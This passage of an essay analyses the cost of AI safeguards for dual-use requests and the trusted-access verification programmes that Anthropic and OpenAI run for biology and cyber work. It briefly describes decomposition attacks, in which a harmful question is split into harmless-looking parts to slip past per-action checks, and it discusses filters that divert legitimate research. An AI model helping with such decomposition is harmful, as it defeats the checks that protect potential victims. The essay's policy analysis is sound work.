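The usual objection to expensive safeguards is that a developer who pays for them will lose customers to one who doesn't. The objection is much weaker if the developer needs them for only a few tasks. Suppose a protected action costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, because several other models check it or a slower, more thoroughly tested model carries it out. If a share s of actions gets this treatment, the total cost compared with no protection is

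(1 − s) + 100s = 1 + 99s

With s at 0.1%, the total is 1.099, so costs rise by about 10%. A company could often arrange its work to keep s small. Banks restrict who can move large sums, and everyone else has to send a request. A company could likewise let most of its AI agents draft changes to a customer database while only a heavily checked agent applies them.

This approach could also reduce collateral loss, because the developer spends more money instead of giving up usefulness. A cheap filter might divert every question about toxins, while a much more expensive review of the whole project could allow the antivenom work to proceed.

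The added cost of 10% assumes that only the 0.1% of actions that are risky get extra protection. If a screening program catches every risky action but also flags 1% of ordinary ones, the protected share rises to about 1.1% and the added cost to about 109%. A program that flags fewer ordinary actions may miss risky ones, which then get no extra protection.

Some risks come from several actions together rather than any single one. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, discusses decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful question into a series of mundane technical ones. Each question might look too ordinary to warrant expensive extra checks. Letting customers choose when to pay for these checks wouldn't solve this, because an attacker has no reason to pay to protect the victims, even if a company might well pay to protect its own database.

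The riskiest tasks may also be among the most valuable and subtle. After the August update, Fable 5's filters still diverted tasks in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a good idea could lead to a new drug. Suppose the riskiest 0.1% of actions produce 10% of a model's total value, and a safeguard makes their results 30% less useful. The model loses 3% of its total value, but an evaluator who weighted every action equally would report a loss of 0.03%.

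The case for concentrated safeguards is strongest when they add checks without making the work worse. Reviewing a database change three times before it goes ahead probably does this. Replacing the best model with a weaker but more predictable one for vaccine design may make the work worse, and the loss would be very hard to measure.

### Trusted access changes who is asking

Trusted access is meant to avoid the trade-off by separating users whom a filter would otherwise treat alike. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests, 10 of them malicious. Scientists send 200,000 of the requests, worth $200 each, and other people send 800,000, worth $20 each. The average benefit is $56, so with H at $10 million the threshold is 5.6 in a million. The actual rate is 10 in a million, so the developer should block everyone.

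Suppose the developer can verify the scientists, and only one of the malicious requests comes from them. Their rate of malicious requests is 5 in a million, well below the threshold of 20 for requests worth $200, so the developer should answer them. The rate among everyone else is about 11 in a million, well above their threshold of 2, so it should refuse them. Answering only the scientists recovers about $40 million of benefit and causes $10 million of expected harm.

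Wybitul proposes a general system of this kind. A classifier assigns each answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Users would need no verification for most topics. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would need a verified email address from an organisation and confirmation from its authorised representative. Third parties that already verify identities would verify users.

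The system would refuse a clearly high-risk question from an unverified user and list the credentials required. In borderline cases, the model would continue while the system kept more detailed logs for later review. Both responses would leave more evidence of mistakes than a silently weakened answer. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model as small expert modules that activate when a given topic comes up and trigger the credential check. These resemble the removable modules described earlier. The paper tests neither the modules nor the access system, so its title overstates what it shows. Wybitul acknowledges that false positives, privacy problems and unequal access would remain.

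### Who qualifies for the existing programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI already run narrower versions. OpenAI offers two routes to looser safeguards in biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. In the latter, OpenAI concedes that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Axios describes OpenAI's arrangement for cybersecurity.

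| Programme | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life sciences professionals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Advanced cyber capabilities on models including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a research purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
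| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI's cyber access | Vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners | Unrestricted access to cyber-capable models |

Anthropic's life sciences programme loosens the biology rules but keeps all other safeguards. OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application. Anthropic's 30-day data retention also applies to Mythos by default, which may deter a drug company with unpublished compounds. Anthropic exempts some cybersecurity customers from this retention until its customer-controlled storage is ready.

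The requirements favour large institutions. OpenAI's biology form has applicants confirm that they have:

- misconduct policies and ways to report violations;
- controls against misuse by their own staff, such as regular access reviews and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who monitors insider threats and use of the programme.

Customers must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone uses their access in violation of the terms, they must cover certain costs to OpenAI, unless they are government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to this. A university or a pharmaceutical company probably has most of this in place, but a three-person laboratory may have nobody to appoint as a monitor who isn't also a user.

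Students can sometimes get access through an institution. OpenAI's approved uses include supervised scientific education, so a doctoral student at an approved university could be covered. Someone studying alone, or at a college that hasn't applied, can't get access this way. Under its discounted plan for scientists, Anthropic verifies the head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. That plan doesn't unlock the blocked biology work, but a verification programme could admit students in the same way.

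Foreign researchers have faced a different obstacle. Before Mythos 5, Anthropic was extending Project Glasswing, its earlier access programme for cyber defenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. After the export-control suspension in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to add foreign partners. Anthropic's November description of Mythos 5.2 refers to vetted organisations without limiting them to the US, but that doesn't show that foreign applicants now have an equal chance.

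The programmes also miss people who need help only occasionally. A family doctor with one odd toxicology question a year won't spend days on an application, and neither will a novelist. Each loss may be small, but there are many such people, and few will tell the developer what they wanted to ask.

### Does this avoid the trade-off?

Verification helps most when it separates honest users from malicious ones, and a job title does this imperfectly. An approved scientist can misuse the model, and a thief can use an approved account. A skilled insider may also do more harm with the answer than a member of the public could. If H is $100 million for such a person, the threshold for a $200 answer falls to 2 in a million, and the verified group's rate of 5 in a million exceeds it. OpenAI's insider controls therefore serve a purpose, even though they exclude some small laboratories.

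People outside the programmes may end up worse off than before. In the example above, the average benefit of a request from the general group falls from $56 to $20 once the scientists leave. The rule then supports a stricter filter for everyone who remains, including a student whose question is worth $200 but who can't get verified.

The developer may also hear less about the student's loss. Professional virologists are the users most likely to notice that the public model handles virology badly, and once they are approved, they have little reason to use it.
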